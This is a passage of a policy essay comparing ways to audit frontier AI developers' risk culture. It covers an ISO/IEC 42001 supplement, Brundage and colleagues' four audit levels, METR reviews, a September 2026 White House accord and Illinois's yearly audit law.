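| The White House accord | The developer | Not covered by the dated commitments | Not covered by the dated commitments | A board committee reviews compliance |
| The Illinois law, from 2028 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | A summary and a redacted report | The authority of senior staff, but not culture by name |

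None of these arrangements includes the random assignment of auditors that Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat. Still, a company can pay for a harsh review of itself. After 15 deaths, the Chemical Safety Board publicly asked for the Baker panel, which BP formed and funded. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, Merritt, who chaired the board, called the panel's work thorough, independent and credible. The panel published its findings, so BP could not hide them. A developer that quietly hires an auditor before any accident faces much less pressure to accept bad news.

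### A supplement to ISO/IEC 42001

Carmakers have tightened ISO 9001 for their industry with a supplement, IATF 16949, which requires suppliers to have a code of conduct and a whistleblowing policy. A similar supplement to ISO/IEC 42001 could require frontier AI developers to include model training and internal use of models in the certificate's scope, protect people who report concerns and run a yearly staff survey.

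This would be the easiest arrangement to introduce, because certification bodies and accreditation already exist. But the auditors doing the assessment may have only a year of experience in AI, and the public would still see little more than a certificate. A useful supplement would also have to require specialists on the team and publication of the main findings.

### Frontier AI auditing and METR's reviews

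Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. A level 1 audit typically takes a few weeks, costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. It can't detect a gap between the company's documents and its practice, which is where a poor risk culture would show.

A Level 2 audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more, whereas Tarnbrook's certification audit took 17.5 auditor-days. Level 2 auditors read decision records and interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams to learn how the company makes decisions in practice. Level 3 auditors have the authority to examine any decision and interview anyone relevant, and they assess safety culture across the company. Someone other than the developer must fund a Level 3 audit. Level 4 is designed to detect deliberate deception, even by a well-resourced company.

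The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes level 3 as possible by early 2027 at best, and only with significant investment. A developer that followed the recommendation would therefore not yet get the full culture assessment.

An auditor could add a confidential survey to a level 2 audit, and there is little reason to wait for level 3. Level 3 is difficult mainly because of its technical requirements, such as continuous monitoring of models and reliable records of all the computing power a company uses. A survey needs none of these, and the Baker panel ran one at five refineries two decades ago.

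Several people who worked on the proposal belong to organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and such organisations could gain work from it. To limit auditors' conflicts of interest, the proposal would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and it calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the developer.

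Brundage and colleagues count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits. METR's reviewers could cover culture better by asking a few more questions, such as who inside the company disagreed with the risk report and how management answered them. But METR needs the developer's agreement to do a review, so a developer with something to hide can decline.

### The White House accord

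Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies added dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

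The auditors may therefore start work before there are standards to audit against. This could help if an experienced auditor persuades a company to set stricter standards, but the auditor would then be judging rules it had helped to write. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The board committee is the most promising part for risk culture, because ISO/IEC 42001 gives the board no duties. To find out whether managers soften bad news, the committee could commission a staff survey and receive the results directly. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

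### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

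The audit rule's scope suits an assessment of risk culture better than the scope of a certificate for one product, because each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers its internal use of models as well as its releases. But the developer writes the framework, so the auditor would face the familiar difficulty that a company can comply easily by promising little. If a developer breaks the law, the attorney general can seek a penalty, which is capped at $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For any company the audit rule covers, $3 million is at most 0.6% of revenue.

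Developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns, which ISO/IEC 42001 only recommends. The auditor may not have to test this reporting channel. In the printed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency, and employees' reports come under a different section. But Latham & Watkins describe the audit as covering the whole act.

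Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive a redacted copy, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that the findings could become evidence in investigations or lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege. A company that takes this advice too far may route every sensitive conversation through its lawyers, and the auditor would learn less from the staff.

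The most useful provision for judging leadership requires a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how it has designated and empowered the senior people responsible for them. An organisation chart can show who holds a post, but not whether that person can stop a launch. An auditor could check this by tracing the last three times one of these people wanted a delay, and by asking their staff in confidence what happened. The auditor's report must also describe the methods used and the information reviewed, so readers should be able to see whether the auditor made these checks or only read the chart, unless the developer redacts that part.
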